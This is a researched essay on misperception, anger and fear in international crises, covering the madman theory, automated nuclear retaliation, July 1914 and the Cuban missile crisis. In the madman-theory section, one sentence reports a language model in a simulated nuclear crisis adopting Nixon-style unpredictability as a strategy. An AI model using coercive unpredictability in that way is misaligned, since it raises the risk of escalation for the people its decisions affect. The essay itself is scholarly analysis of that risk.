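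The plan failed. Nguyen Co Thach, a North Vietnamese diplomat, later explained that Nixon was gradually withdrawing American troops, which kept weakening his threat. Dobrynin took the performance as a sign of weakness. Pauly and McDermott say that the North Vietnamese saw a man fully in control and trying to manipulate them, although Nixon drank heavily and probably had less control of himself than they believed. The flights were dangerous. Two of the bombers came so close to each other that a classified report called the operation unsafe.

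*Crazy Like a Fox?* (2019), also by McManus, was the first large statistical test of the madman theory. It used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness and examined how often other states started military disputes with them. It found that seeming mad weakened deterrence. Other states were about 1.4 times as likely to target leaders with a slight reputation for madness as leaders with none, and a strong reputation had a much larger effect. When leaders with a strong reputation started disputes themselves, their targets were more likely to fight back. In McManus's 2020 correction, which fixed an error in the measure of military power, a slight reputation did help leaders whose country had less than about 40% of the two sides' combined capabilities.

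These results depend on relatively few cases, even though the deterrence test has 62,384 observations. Saddam Hussein is one of the two leaders in 12 of the 20 observations that most influence its result. In the bargaining test, leaders with a strong reputation for madness started only about 14 of the 759 disputes. News reports may also call leaders mad because those leaders are already in conflict with other states, although McManus used reputations from the previous year and accounted for recent disputes.

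McManus's explanation is that a madman's promises are not credible. If the madman may attack anyway, giving in brings no safety, so a rival might as well resist. McManus therefore argues that apparent madness should work best when it is an extreme attachment to a single issue, because a rival can hope to satisfy it. During the Sudetenland crisis of 1938, other governments at first thought Hitler had this kind of attachment to uniting Germans in one state. A leader who seems extreme about everything, or who seems not to weigh consequences, gives a rival less reason to concede. McManus illustrates the theory with four leaders and warns that other factors also affected what happened to them.

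Other kinds of research offer more support for anger as a bargaining tool. McManus cites psychological studies in which displays of anger and volatility helped people win concessions in negotiations, and work on the Berlin crisis in which anger was taken seriously when it came from leaders who were usually calm. *Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz 2023) reports five survey experiments in which seeming mad gave leaders limited advantages abroad and significantly harmed them politically at home.

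In one simulated nuclear crisis, a language model used unpredictability as a strategy, as Nixon had. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) argues that Donald Trump may be doing openly with Iran what Nixon did in secret. Doing it openly does not solve Nixon's problem, because a rival who recognises the strategy has less reason to fear the madness.

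### Retaliation without anger

A state might be able to keep its threats credible without relying on anyone's emotions. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi allow that leaders do not have to be vengeful if their policy has the same effect as revenge, so that retaliation is certain, automatic, irreversible and disproportionate to the attack.

The Soviet Union came close to building such a policy into a machine. Its Perimeter system, also called "Dead Hand", may still exist in some form. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once activated, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. A human therefore still decided whether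 to launch, but it was someone who might find it easier to do so.

In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed a system for the United States that would go further than Perimeter. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), it would determine the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat. The difference matters in a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a computer error and did not pass the warning on. Perimeter's sensors would have detected no explosions that night, but a system that acted on warnings of incoming missiles might have launched.

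Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation makes threats more believable because a computer will go through with a catastrophic launch unless it is programmed not to. They compare this to a driver in a game of chicken throwing the steering wheel out of the car. To test the argument, they asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin will decide himself whether to launch, while in the other, an AI system will launch automatically when Russia's sensors detect a NATO attack.

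In a 2023 survey of 800 members of the public, people who read the version with an automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the other version. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's line (20% versus 10.9%). A 2024 survey of about 1,060 people, which used milder wording, again found that automation made the threat more credible, but the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

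Schwartz and Horowitz then showed both versions to 117 members of the UK Parliament. Support for crossing the line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Yet the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system, or may have thought the automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down.

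The experiments assume away one of the hardest parts of making such a threat, which is getting the other side to believe it. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. In a real crisis, a government would have to wonder whether the system existed and whether someone in Moscow could switch it off.

### Believable threats and the risk of war

More credible threats do not necessarily mean fewer wars. In the Estonian scenario, the credible threat protects an invasion. In War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz make the same point about the usual case for automated retaliation, which assumes that the state using it only wants to deter an attack on itself. If NATO also had a system that automatically bombed any invader of Estonia, both sides' threats would be completely credible, and the invasion would start a nuclear war that neither side could stop.

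Anger can also cause a war that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose A and B are disputing a prize worth 100, on the same terms as before, and that B is weak, so war costs it 25. If B is angry, however, the satisfaction of revenge offsets most of that, and the cost feels like only 5. If A knows that B is calm, it offers 15, B accepts, and there is no war. If A sees a 40% chance that B is angry, it still does better on average by offering 15, but an angry B will fight, so the risk of war rises from zero to 40%. B's anger doesn't get it a larger offer, and in lives and money a war is also worth just 15 to B.

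A offers 35 and avoids war altogether only when the chance of anger is above 4/7, or about 57%. In the nuclear example, a chance of one in eleven was enough because the attacker stood to lose ten times what it could gain. A small chance of an angry response can therefore prevent a nuclear attack but still cause wars over smaller stakes, where the other side is more willing to gamble.

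## July 1914: what the documents show about misperception

Writers on international crises cite the First World War more often than any other as a war nobody intended. Jack Levy tests this view in a chapter of Goertz and Levy's *Explaining War and Peace* (2007). For each decision in the crisis, he asks what leaders wanted, what they believed and what else they could have done.

### From Sarajevo to general war

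On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary's leaders feared that Serbia was winning the loyalty of their Slavic subjects, and the murder gave them an occasion to crush Serbia. On 5 and 6 July Germany promised its support, in what historians call the "blank cheque". Both governments hoped for a local war in which Austria-Hungary would beat Serbia quickly, while shock at the murder and German warnings kept Russia out.

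This estimate was the first to prove wrong, and delay made it less realistic. The Austrian army needed two weeks to mobilise, Hungary's prime minister opposed war until 14 July, and many soldiers were away on harvest leave. Austria also wanted to wait until the French president had finished a visit to Russia. On 23 July it sent Serbia an ultimatum that it expected Serbia to reject. Serbia accepted nearly all the terms, but Austria still declared war on 28 July.

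Germany had encouraged Austria to believe that Britain would stay out of a war even if Russia and France joined in. On 26 July the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, said, "We are sure of English neutrality." Three days later the German ambassador in London passed on a warning from the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, that Britain could not stand aside from a war involving France.

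Also on 29 July, Russia ordered part of its army to mobilise against Austria alone. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, had thought this would put pressure on Austria without bringing in Germany, and Jagow had told foreign ambassadors as much. But Austria would have had to mobilise fully in reply, and its alliance would then have drawn in Germany. A partial mobilisation would also have disrupted the railways Russia needed for mobilising against Germany. The tsar ordered general mobilisation for 31 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later. On 4 August it invaded Belgium, and Britain declared war.

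Many German generals had expected Britain to fight, but they thought the war, which lasted more than four years, would be too short for British troops to matter. Others in Berlin may have been less confident. *The 1914 Case* (Holsti, 1965) quotes Admiral Tirpitz's statement that the German government was "deeply convinced of its hopelessness" from the start. Tirpitz published this in 1919, after the defeat, when he had good reason to blame the civilians.

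### Choices for the enemy, necessity at home

Holsti used the messages that leaders sent and received in 1914 to study the effects of stress. Moderate stress can help performance, but severe stress impairs judgement, as George (1986) explains in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*. Holsti predicted that as stress rose, leaders would pay more attention to time pressure and think more about the immediate future than the distant one. He also expected them to see fewer options for themselves and more for their opponents.

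The messages came from the published diplomatic papers of Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia. Coders marked statements about time and about whether a government had a choice. Their reliability was 0.87, where 1 means perfect agreement. Holsti divided the crisis into twelve periods with roughly equal amounts of text, so the early periods cover more days than the late ones. He ranked the periods by how often leaders treated time as important, and compared those before 29 July with those from 29 July to 4 August.

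In *An Analysis of Crisis Decision-Making*, a thesis on the Spanish-American War, Vanderelst (1969) reports that Holsti's findings supported the predictions about both time and options. For example, the messages show that Kaiser Wilhelm II and Grey each believed somebody else could still stop the war. The Kaiser told the tsar that he would not be to blame for the coming disaster and that the tsar could still prevent it. He also thought that Grey could calm the crisis with "a serious word to Petersburg and Paris". Grey wrote that mediation could begin if Germany would only "press the button".

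Leaders sometimes claim to have no choice as a tactic, to leave the opponent to decide whether there will be a war, but Holsti found that the most private documents, such as the Kaiser's marginal notes on telegrams, differed little from the rest. A more serious difficulty is that leaders may have seen fewer options because they had fewer. Comparing early and late periods cannot separate the effects of stress from those of everything else that changed after 28 July.

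Levy concludes that Russia could have waited several more days without harming its interests, although its leaders thought they had to hurry. Austria could not invade Serbia until 12 August, and the more troops it committed there, the fewer it would have left to face Russia. Holsti found a similar mistake across Europe. In the last week of the crisis, leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could deliver a sudden, crippling blow and meant to do so, although no country in 1914 had that ability.

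### Exaggerating the other side's ambitions

On 25 July the tsar approved a proposal that included mobilising Russia's Black Sea fleet and added the words "and Baltic" by hand. None of his ministers pointed out that mobilising the Baltic fleet would be a hostile act towards Germany. That fleet was no match for the German navy, but it alarmed the Kaiser. When his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, asked him to leave the German fleet in Norway, he refused, citing the danger from Russian torpedo boats.

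Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, looked for this kind of exaggeration in British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents. He measured "power motive imagery", which is language about controlling, influencing or impressing others. Each side's reports exaggerated this language in the other side's statements and downplayed it in their own. The gap widened during the crisis, so each side looked more threatening to the other.

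Winter found no such pattern in American and Soviet newspapers during the Cuban missile crisis, which ended peacefully. Two crises are too few to show that the exaggeration helps cause war, since a crisis already heading for war may also produce the exaggeration. The 1962 comparison used only newspapers, and the Soviet government controlled its press, so the Soviet articles may not reveal what its leaders privately believed.

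In 1914 both sides tended to exaggerate each other's hostility, a bias that the spiral model would predict. But German leaders made the opposite mistake about Britain, underestimating its readiness to fight them. A system that corrected only for exaggerated hostility would have left that mistake in place or made it worse.

### Which mistakes changed the outcome?

Historians disagree about how far the war resulted from mistakes. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders knowingly provoked a great-power war. In his account, they wanted to secure Germany's position in Europe and to fight Russia before it finished enlarging its army and modernising its railways, which they expected by 1917. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2013) spreads the blame among leaders in several capitals who misjudged one another. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War* (2014),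 say that scholars have increasingly challenged the focus on Germany, though it still has defenders.

Levy argues that Germany wanted a local war. Jarausch (2012) similarly argues in *The illusion of limited war*, first published in 1969, that Bethmann preferred a local war and was willing to gamble on a continental war with Russia and France, but abhorred a world war, meaning one that Britain joined. Levy ranks the possible outcomes for each government as follows.

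| Government | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary and Germany | Local war | Continental war | Negotiated peace | World war |
| Russia | Negotiated peace | World war | Continental war | Local war |
| France | Negotiated peace | Local war | World war | Continental war |
| Britain | Negotiated peace | Local war | Unclear | Unclear |

All five governments preferred a negotiated peace to the war they got. If they had all known that Britain would stay out, Russia would still have intervened, because it preferred a continental war to letting Austria crush Serbia. Austria and Germany would still have gone ahead, because they preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace. If Levy's ranking of these preferences is right, Austria and Germany's mistaken hope of a local war did not change their choice, but their belief in British neutrality did, because they would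 have accepted a negotiated peace rather than fight Britain as well.

Fischer's view of Germany leads to the same conclusion. He thought its leaders preferred a continental war to any other outcome, but he agreed that Bethmann wanted Britain to stay neutral. Germany's hope that the war would stay local matters only if its leaders would have chosen a negotiated peace over a continental war, as some historians who consider the war inadvertent believe. We therefore need to establish what the leaders wanted before we can decide which false beliefs led to war.

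Bethmann's behaviour supports the view that Britain was decisive. After Grey's warning reached Berlin, Bethmann sent Austria urgent telegrams that night, asking it to accept mediation and to halt its army in Belgrade, the Serbian capital. The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks Bethmann was reacting to Russia's partial mobilisation. Levy replies that Bethmann had described that step as "far from meaning war" and that the tone of his telegrams changed most after the news from London. Dale Copeland thinks the appeals were a charade to make Germany look innocent. Bethmann never threatened to abandon Austria outright, and he dropped his proposal on the evening of 30 July, after reports that Russia was about to mobilise fully.

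### Was Germany's belief about Britain biased?

The blank cheque was a miscalculation if Germany would have held Austria back had it judged Britain's response correctly. It is harder to say whether bias produced the error, though wishful thinking probably played some part. Prince Lichnowsky, the ambassador in London, had sent earlier warnings, but he was out of favour in Berlin and his superiors may have discounted them. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had argued in 1913 that Britain would join a war between Germany and France.

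Levy checks for wishful thinking by asking what other governments believed. France and Russia were also uncertain whether Britain would help them, although they badly wanted its help and wishful thinking should have made them confident of getting it. Grey was uncertain as well, and on 1 August the British cabinet was still refusing to send an army to the Continent. Even an unbiased forecaster in Berlin could not have reported Britain's decision in early July, because Britain had not yet made it.

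A good forecaster could still have warned that British intervention was a serious possibility, but it is unclear whether the warning would have been enough. Levy finds it difficult to establish how much risk of a world war German leaders would accept, though the generals would accept more than the civilians.

Grey could have reduced Germany's doubt about what Britain would do. Levy thinks that an informal warning before 23 July, or perhaps as late as 27 July, would have led Germany to restrain Austria. But Grey worried that a clear commitment would encourage Russia to take more risks. About three-quarters of the Liberal ministers also opposed joining a war, and five threatened to resign if Britain decided to fight for France. Germany was uncertain partly because Britain had reasons to stay vague, as bargaining theory describes.

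Emotion affected some of the decisions, but it did not always push leaders toward war. Count Berchtold, Austria's foreign minister, had hoped for an agreement with Serbia and felt humiliated when he failed to get one. *The First World War and the End of the Habsburg Monarchy* says he did not want to show weakness again. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow thinks stress made Bethmann swing between overconfidence and fatalism in the last days of July. But Bethmann's dread of a world war also drove his one real attempt to stop Austria.

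### Mistakes that leaders inherited

Germany's Schlieffen Plan dealt with the danger of a two-front war by attacking France first, through neutral Belgium. Mobilisation included seizing the forts and railway lines at Liège, in Belgium, so Germany could not mobilise fully and then wait. The invasion of Belgium persuaded reluctant British ministers to fight. Bethmann had built his policy on keeping Britain out, but he did not learn until 31 July that the invasion had to start on the third day of mobilisation. The generals had barely consulted civilians about the plan, and in 1912 Moltke had refused Jagow's request to reconsider the route through Belgium.

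On 1 August Lichnowsky reported that Britain would stay neutral if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser then wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke told him this was impossible because nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. The Kaiser overruled him, but the report turned out to be wrong, so the army never had to attempt the move. If the Kaiser had been calmer, he would still have had the same plan and heard the same objection from Moltke.

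Sazonov's mistake about partial mobilisation came largely from ignorance. Russia's chief of staff had been in the job for only five months, did not know the details of mobilisation and did not warn Sazonov. Anyone who knew the plans, or an AI adviser with access to them, could have corrected the mistake. But Levy doubts that correcting it would necessarily have saved the peace. Without Russia's early mobilisation, Grey might not have sent the warning that made Germany try to restrain Austria.

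The plans rested partly on an exaggerated faith in attack. Van Evera (1984) quotes the French chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, saying that his army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive", and similar ideas were common in Germany. Staff officers had built this belief into their plans long before any leader felt the stress of July. Levy accepts that the plans made the crisis worse, but he does not consider them the main cause of the war, because they were a product of the alliances, rivalries and strategic ideas of the time.

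### What one war can prove

Levy considers the leaders' mistakes less important than their interests and constraints, even though he thinks no war would have started in 1914 without Germany's mistake about Britain. He thinks that if Britain's warning had come in time, the motives for war would have remained after the crisis, and Germany would soon have found another occasion to fight Russia. He adds that even successfully managed crises contain many misperceptions.

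Lebow, in the same volume, disagrees about what would have followed. He argues that Germany's fear of a two-front war, Austria's troubles in the Balkans and Russia's recent humiliations made a general war likely for only about two years. The murder that set off the war depended on chance, because the archduke's procession took a wrong turn and his car stopped in front of Princip. Lebow thinks the danger might have passed if the procession had kept to its route, but neither view can be tested.

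There is so much evidence about July 1914 that it is easy to find support for either view. Levy and Vasquez quote the historian Paul Kennedy's remark that there is enough "to suit any a priori hypothesis". They also warn against testing a theory on the case that inspired it, which is a particular risk here because so many theories of war draw on 1914. They recommend comparing 1914 with the crises of 1905, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13, none of which led to a general war. Leaders were presumably prone to wishful thinking in those years too, so it alone cannot explain why war came in 1914.

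A single case can still matter to a government deciding how much risk to run. Holsti noted that if the pattern he found in 1914 appeared in only one crisis in ten, a social scientist might reject his hypotheses. But he thought even that rate would not justify complacency in a world with nuclear weapons.

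## Cuba 1962: error, fear and luck

The Cuban missile crisis ended without a war, although both sides made mistakes as serious as those of July 1914. In May 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, within reach of most of the United States. An American U-2 spy plane photographed them on 14 October, and President John F. Kennedy learned of them two days later. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade, while his forces prepared to bomb and invade the island. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

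### What each side got wrong

Khrushchev expected the missiles to stay hidden until they were ready and Kennedy to live with them after that. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, traces the second belief to Khrushchev's own position: he had to put up with American missiles in Turkey, so he was sure Kennedy would put up with Soviet ones in Cuba. Khrushchev did not ask his intelligence analysts how Washington would react. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned him of a political explosion in the United States, but Khrushchev went ahead. Richard Ned Lebow thinks anger clouded Khrushchev's judgement and kept him from seeing the pressures on Kennedy.

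American analysts made the opposite mistake without any sign of anger or panic. On 19 September they concluded in a national intelligence estimate that putting such missiles in Cuba would be "incompatible with Soviet policy as we presently estimate it". That night, a CIA informant at a Cuban port watched a Soviet ship unload rockets more than 20 metres long. An analyst commented that they were probably anti-aircraft missiles, which are about half that length. As Dobbs (2008) points out in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the informant was right, but his report contradicted an estimate based largely on how the Soviet Union had behaved before.

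Kennedy had warned in early September that the "gravest issues" would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive weapons in Cuba. By then Khrushchev had already decided to send them, and he responded to the warning by adding more short-range nuclear weapons. On 16 October Kennedy regretted having committed himself. Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* quotes the transcript, in which he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said we don't care."

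Washington also underestimated the Soviet forces on the island. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told Kennedy on 20 October that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet technicians in Cuba. In fact there were about 43,000 Soviet troops, with roughly 100 tactical nuclear warheads meant for use against an invasion force (Dobbs counts 98 and Morgan 104). American officials did not learn about these warheads until 1992. On 26 October 1962 the CIA director had shown Kennedy a photograph of a launcher that could fire them and mentioned the possibility of tactical nuclear weapons, but nobody pursued it.

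The military chiefs were recommending an invasion, which Morgan thinks would probably have resulted in nuclear use. Because Kennedy did not invade, this false belief never led to a miscalculation.

### Two spy planes on 27 October

On 27 October a Soviet battery shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to fire on these planes, but the officers there expected an American invasion at any moment and feared that the plane's photographs would help the invaders. They could not reach their commander, so his deputy gave the order to fire. Kennedy had said he would respond to a shootdown by attacking the battery responsible, but he decided to wait. His advisers could not understand why Moscow would shoot down a plane while offering a deal.

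Another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Far East the same day. Its pilot, Charles Maultsby, had been flying towards the North Pole to collect air samples when the northern lights blinded him and he lost his way. Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles went up to protect him. Kennedy did not know that such flights were still taking place. According to Dobbs's reconstruction, the Strategic Air Command took an hour and a half to tell McNamara that the plane was in Soviet airspace. Khrushchev later told Kennedy that an intrusion like this could "push us to a fateful step".

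Glaeser (2025) argues in *Driving Toward Nuclear War* that both leaders were losing control of their forces, yet each assumed the other still had control. Pauly and McDermott describe this tendency to see the enemy as more disciplined than it is.

### How close did the submarine B-59 come to firing?

The best-known near miss of 27 October involved B-59, a Soviet submarine with one nuclear torpedo. American records from the time confirm that destroyers tracked it, dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface, and saw it come up that evening. Soviet commanders drafted a report on the mission in December 1962, but it does not mention any incident on board. The story of the torpedo comes entirely from conflicting recollections made public from 1995 onwards.

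*Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* describes crewmen fainting from heat and bad air while explosions shook the hull. Orlov led the radio-intercept team on board. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow and thought war might have begun. Furious, he ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo. He then consulted two officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

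In an interview recorded by the National Security Archive (2022), Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said the incident happened after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft were firing warning shots and shining searchlights at the submarine. Savitsky mistook this for an attack, called for an urgent dive and ordered the torpedo prepared. But a signalling officer was blocking the ladder with his equipment, which gave Arkhipov time to see that the Americans were only signalling and to calm Savitsky down. In his account, the order never reached the torpedo officer.

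Arkhipov's own account supports parts of Ketov's. Arkhipov (1997), in *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes low-flying planes, gunfire and a searchlight so bright that the captain could not give any orders. He says a captain might instinctively have dived after the first shots and believed war had begun. But he does not mention his own part or any order to prepare the nuclear torpedo.

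None of the three accounts describes a veto by Arkhipov, although in a popular version, which Nautilus repeats, he vetoed two senior officers who wanted to fire. In Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), the historian Sergey Radchenko calls the evidence for the story weak because it is all oral history. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes another historian who called the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions "exceedingly small".

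The pursuit and the surfacing are well documented. Other crew members also remembered Savitsky calling for the torpedo, so some outburst is plausible, but none of them saw what happened on the conning tower. Nobody can say how close he came to firing. If Orlov or Ketov is broadly right, the incident is good evidence for keeping angry or panicking people away from weapons. But Savitsky was also cut off from Moscow, and the American instructions on surfacing signals had probably never reached him. A calm captain with the same information could still have wondered whether war had started.

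### Fear as a brake

In *The Shattered Crystal Ball* (1990), the psychologist James Blight argues that fear helped to prevent a war. Several political theorists had suggested that leaders in earlier crises would have turned back if a crystal ball had shown them the war ahead. Blight argues that Kennedy and Khrushchev did look ahead, and realised that they could no longer predict or control what would happen next. In his view, this frightened them into acting more carefully and judging each other more accurately.

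Kennedy and Khrushchev's letters and the White House tapes offer some support for this. On 26 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that war ends only when it has "rolled through cities and villages", and compared the crisis to a knotted rope that would tighten as both sides pulled until neither could untie it. Kennedy at first favoured an air strike. By 27 October he was arguing for the exchange of missiles against most of his advisers, and he did not retaliate for the loss of the U-2.

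Fidel Castro, expecting an invasion, sent Khrushchev a letter that amounted to a request for a nuclear first strike if the Americans landed. Khrushchev later told his ambassador in Havana that the ambassador's telegram about this had influenced his decision to accept Kennedy's terms. But he had sent both of his offers to Kennedy before he learned of Castro's letter or the shootdown, so those shocks may explain why he closed the deal so quickly but not why he proposed it. He had also been careful earlier in the crisis, when he turned back the ships carrying missiles more than a day before 24 October, the day Americans believed a clash at sea was imminent.

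The evidence that the leaders became more accurate is weaker. Kennedy did ask more questions about Khrushchev's motives as the crisis went on, and Khrushchev learned that Kennedy would not accept the missiles. But he could have learned this from the blockade without being afraid. On 27 October, Kennedy still did not know about the tactical warheads and still assumed Moscow had ordered the shootdown. Blight also relied partly on what surviving officials remembered 25 years later, when they knew caution had worked.

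Fear also pushed Khrushchev into taking risks. Morgan explains Khrushchev's original gamble partly through prospect theory, which holds that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Khrushchev feared losing Cuba, and with it his own prestige. Robin Markwica's book *Emotional Choices*, which Morgan discusses, finds that fear influenced half of Khrushchev's eight major decisions in the crisis. His fear of losing Cuba helped to start the crisis, which later ended partly because he feared nuclear war.

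### Understanding what Khrushchev needed

The psychologist Ralph White used the term "realistic empathy" for understanding how a situation looks to an opponent, without necessarily sympathizing or agreeing. White thought it was the best corrective for the misperceptions that lead to war. Khrushchev's analogy with Turkey shows how such an attempt can go wrong. He worked out what he would have done in Kennedy's position, but not what Kennedy, facing elections and hostile critics, was likely to do.

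Kennedy's advisers did little better at first. Bernstein finds that they hardly considered three likely Soviet motives: protecting Cuba, reducing the American lead in long-range missiles, and responding to the American missiles in Turkey. Yet some of them knew that the CIA had been secretly attacking Cuba. Kennedy remarked that the Soviet move was like the United States putting missiles in Turkey, and an adviser reminded him that it already had.

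Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev personally, understood him better. On 27 October Kennedy doubted that negotiation would get the missiles out of Cuba. Thompson disagreed. He thought Khrushchev needed to be able to tell his own side that he had saved Cuba from invasion. A promise not to invade would let him say so, and Kennedy would give up little by making it unless he still hoped to overthrow Castro by force. Thompson opposed trading away the missiles in Turkey because he thought Khrushchev would settle for less. Kennedy secretly offered them anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the promise alone would have been enough.

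Thompson was able to contribute because he knew Khrushchev, whether or not he was afraid. Fear may have made Kennedy more willing to listen. McNamara later concluded that leaders should try to see a crisis as their adversary does, but Bernstein adds that McNamara also came to believe such crises cannot be managed and must be avoided.

### Did stress make officials think less clearly?

Holsti had argued that stress narrowed leaders' view of their options in 1914. Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995), in *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis*, looked for a similar effect among Kennedy's officials. Integrative complexity measures how many considerations a speaker recognises and how well the speaker connects them. A statement that presents only one side of a question scores low, one that presents competing considerations scores higher, and one that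 explains how they fit together scores higher still.

The officials' scores stayed moderate even at the most dangerous moments. The changes over time were consistent with the ideas that people think harder when a problem becomes important and that severe stress eventually wears them down. Private statements were significantly more complex than public ones, so a study of speeches alone would have underrated the officials' thinking. Hawks and doves did not differ significantly.

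These results are evidence against the idea that fear crippled American decision-making, but they do not show that fear improved anyone's estimates. A speaker can weigh many considerations and still be wrong about an important one, such as whether the troops defending a beach have nuclear weapons. The study also covers only the American side, so it cannot test Blight's claim about Khrushchev.

### Deterrence without fear

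Khrushchev may have retreated simply because he was in a much weaker position. Bernstein estimates that the United States could have launched about 3,000 nuclear weapons in a first salvo, and the Soviet Union about 250. American conventional forces around Cuba were also far stronger. Dobbs concludes that Khrushchev had no real option but to back down. On this view, the blockade and the preparations for an invasion showed him that Kennedy was more resolved than he had thought, and a perfectly calm leader would have drawn the same conclusion.

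Deterrence can also explain Kennedy's restraint, since a strike with 250 nuclear weapons would have been a catastrophe for the United States. It explains Khrushchev's early decision to turn back his ships better than Blight's theory does. Blight's theory explains events better only where a leader reacted to a loss of control. For example, the shootdown over Cuba did not change the balance of forces, but it seems to have made Khrushchev more anxious to settle.

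A calm leader could have reached the same decision after noticing that local officers were disobeying orders. But Bernstein finds that Kennedy's advisers usually assumed their plans would work and that nobody would misunderstand or violate an important order. Fear may have drawn attention to a risk that calmer planning had left out. A decision-maker without fear would have to include that risk in its estimates from the start.

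### Luck, institutions and elections

In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Benoît Pelopidas (2017) objects to explanations that give too much credit to anyone's management of the crisis, and argues that scholars should take luck seriously as a reason for survival. He argues that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, and challenges the assumption that these weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. He studies how French officials and experts interpreted the crisis, and finds some sources of this overconfidence especially acute in France.

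Several events of October 1962 fit this argument. During the crisis, the United States test-launched an intercontinental missile from California, which Soviet observers might have taken for the start of an attack. If Ketov is right, a man with signalling equipment happened to be standing in Savitsky's way. Dean Acheson, who advised Kennedy, attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck". But the outcome also depended on Kennedy's choice not to retaliate for the downed U-2 and Khrushchev's choice to turn his ships around.

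Glaeser traces the danger to institutions rather than to individual leaders. Soldiers who expect battle pay more attention to nearby officers and immediate threats, and less to distant headquarters. Communications may fail, so governments also have to give crews the means to fire before they give the order. The risk of unauthorised action therefore grows as a crisis worsens, even if the president and the premier stay calm. Local judgement can also prevent disaster, as Arkhipov's may have done. Glaeser doubts that AI would solve the problem, because the system would then depend on algorithms that learned from the past and might not suit a new situation.

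American elections added a second source of danger. McNamara told Kennedy's advisers that the missiles were "a domestic political problem" and not really a military one. Republicans had made Cuba an issue in the November congressional elections, and Kennedy himself had accused the previous administration of losing the island. He and his brother Robert agreed that Congress would have impeached him if he had done nothing. Glaeser thinks Kennedy would more likely than not have invaded if Khrushchev had held firm.

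Dobbs's evidence makes this less certain, because Kennedy was also preparing for a public exchange of missiles in case he needed one. But the political pressure was strong enough that he kept the actual exchange secret, and better estimates of Soviet intentions would not have removed that pressure. An accurate adviser might even have told Kennedy that accepting the missiles was dangerous for his presidency, even though invading Cuba was dangerous for the country.

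### The missing cases

All these explanations have to rely on crises that ended without nuclear war, a survivorship problem that hides how often restraint fails. Suppose fear makes leaders careful in seven nuclear crises out of ten and reckless in the other three, and that recklessness leads to a war that no historian survives. Any historian would then see only the careful leaders and might conclude that fear always makes leaders careful.

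The small number of crises also makes it hard to estimate how dangerous each one was. If the chance of nuclear war in each crisis were 1%, the world would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten crises without one. If it were 10%, the chance would still be about 35%. Ten peaceful endings would therefore favour the lower figure without ruling out the higher one. They would be even weaker evidence of whether fear, calculation or luck had prevented war.

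Researchers can partly get around this by studying non-nuclear wars, which leave survivors and documents. In July 1914 Bethmann's dread of a world war led him to urge restraint on Austria, but war came anyway. Researchers can also look for smaller failures in crises that ended peacefully. In Cuba on 27 October, for example, Soviet officers' fear of an invasion led them to shoot down a plane that Khrushchev had told them to leave alone.

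## Experiments on how people judge under threat

Real crises are too few to show how often leaders make a particular mistake, but psychologists can put hundreds of people through the same decision. In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) listed the biases that such experiments uncovered over several decades and noticed that almost all favoured hawkish choices. They call a choice hawkish if it shows more suspicion or aggression, or less willingness to trust and concede, than a well-informed outsider would think right. A leader who hears a hawk and a dove argue will therefore tend to find the hawk's arguments more persuasive than they should be.

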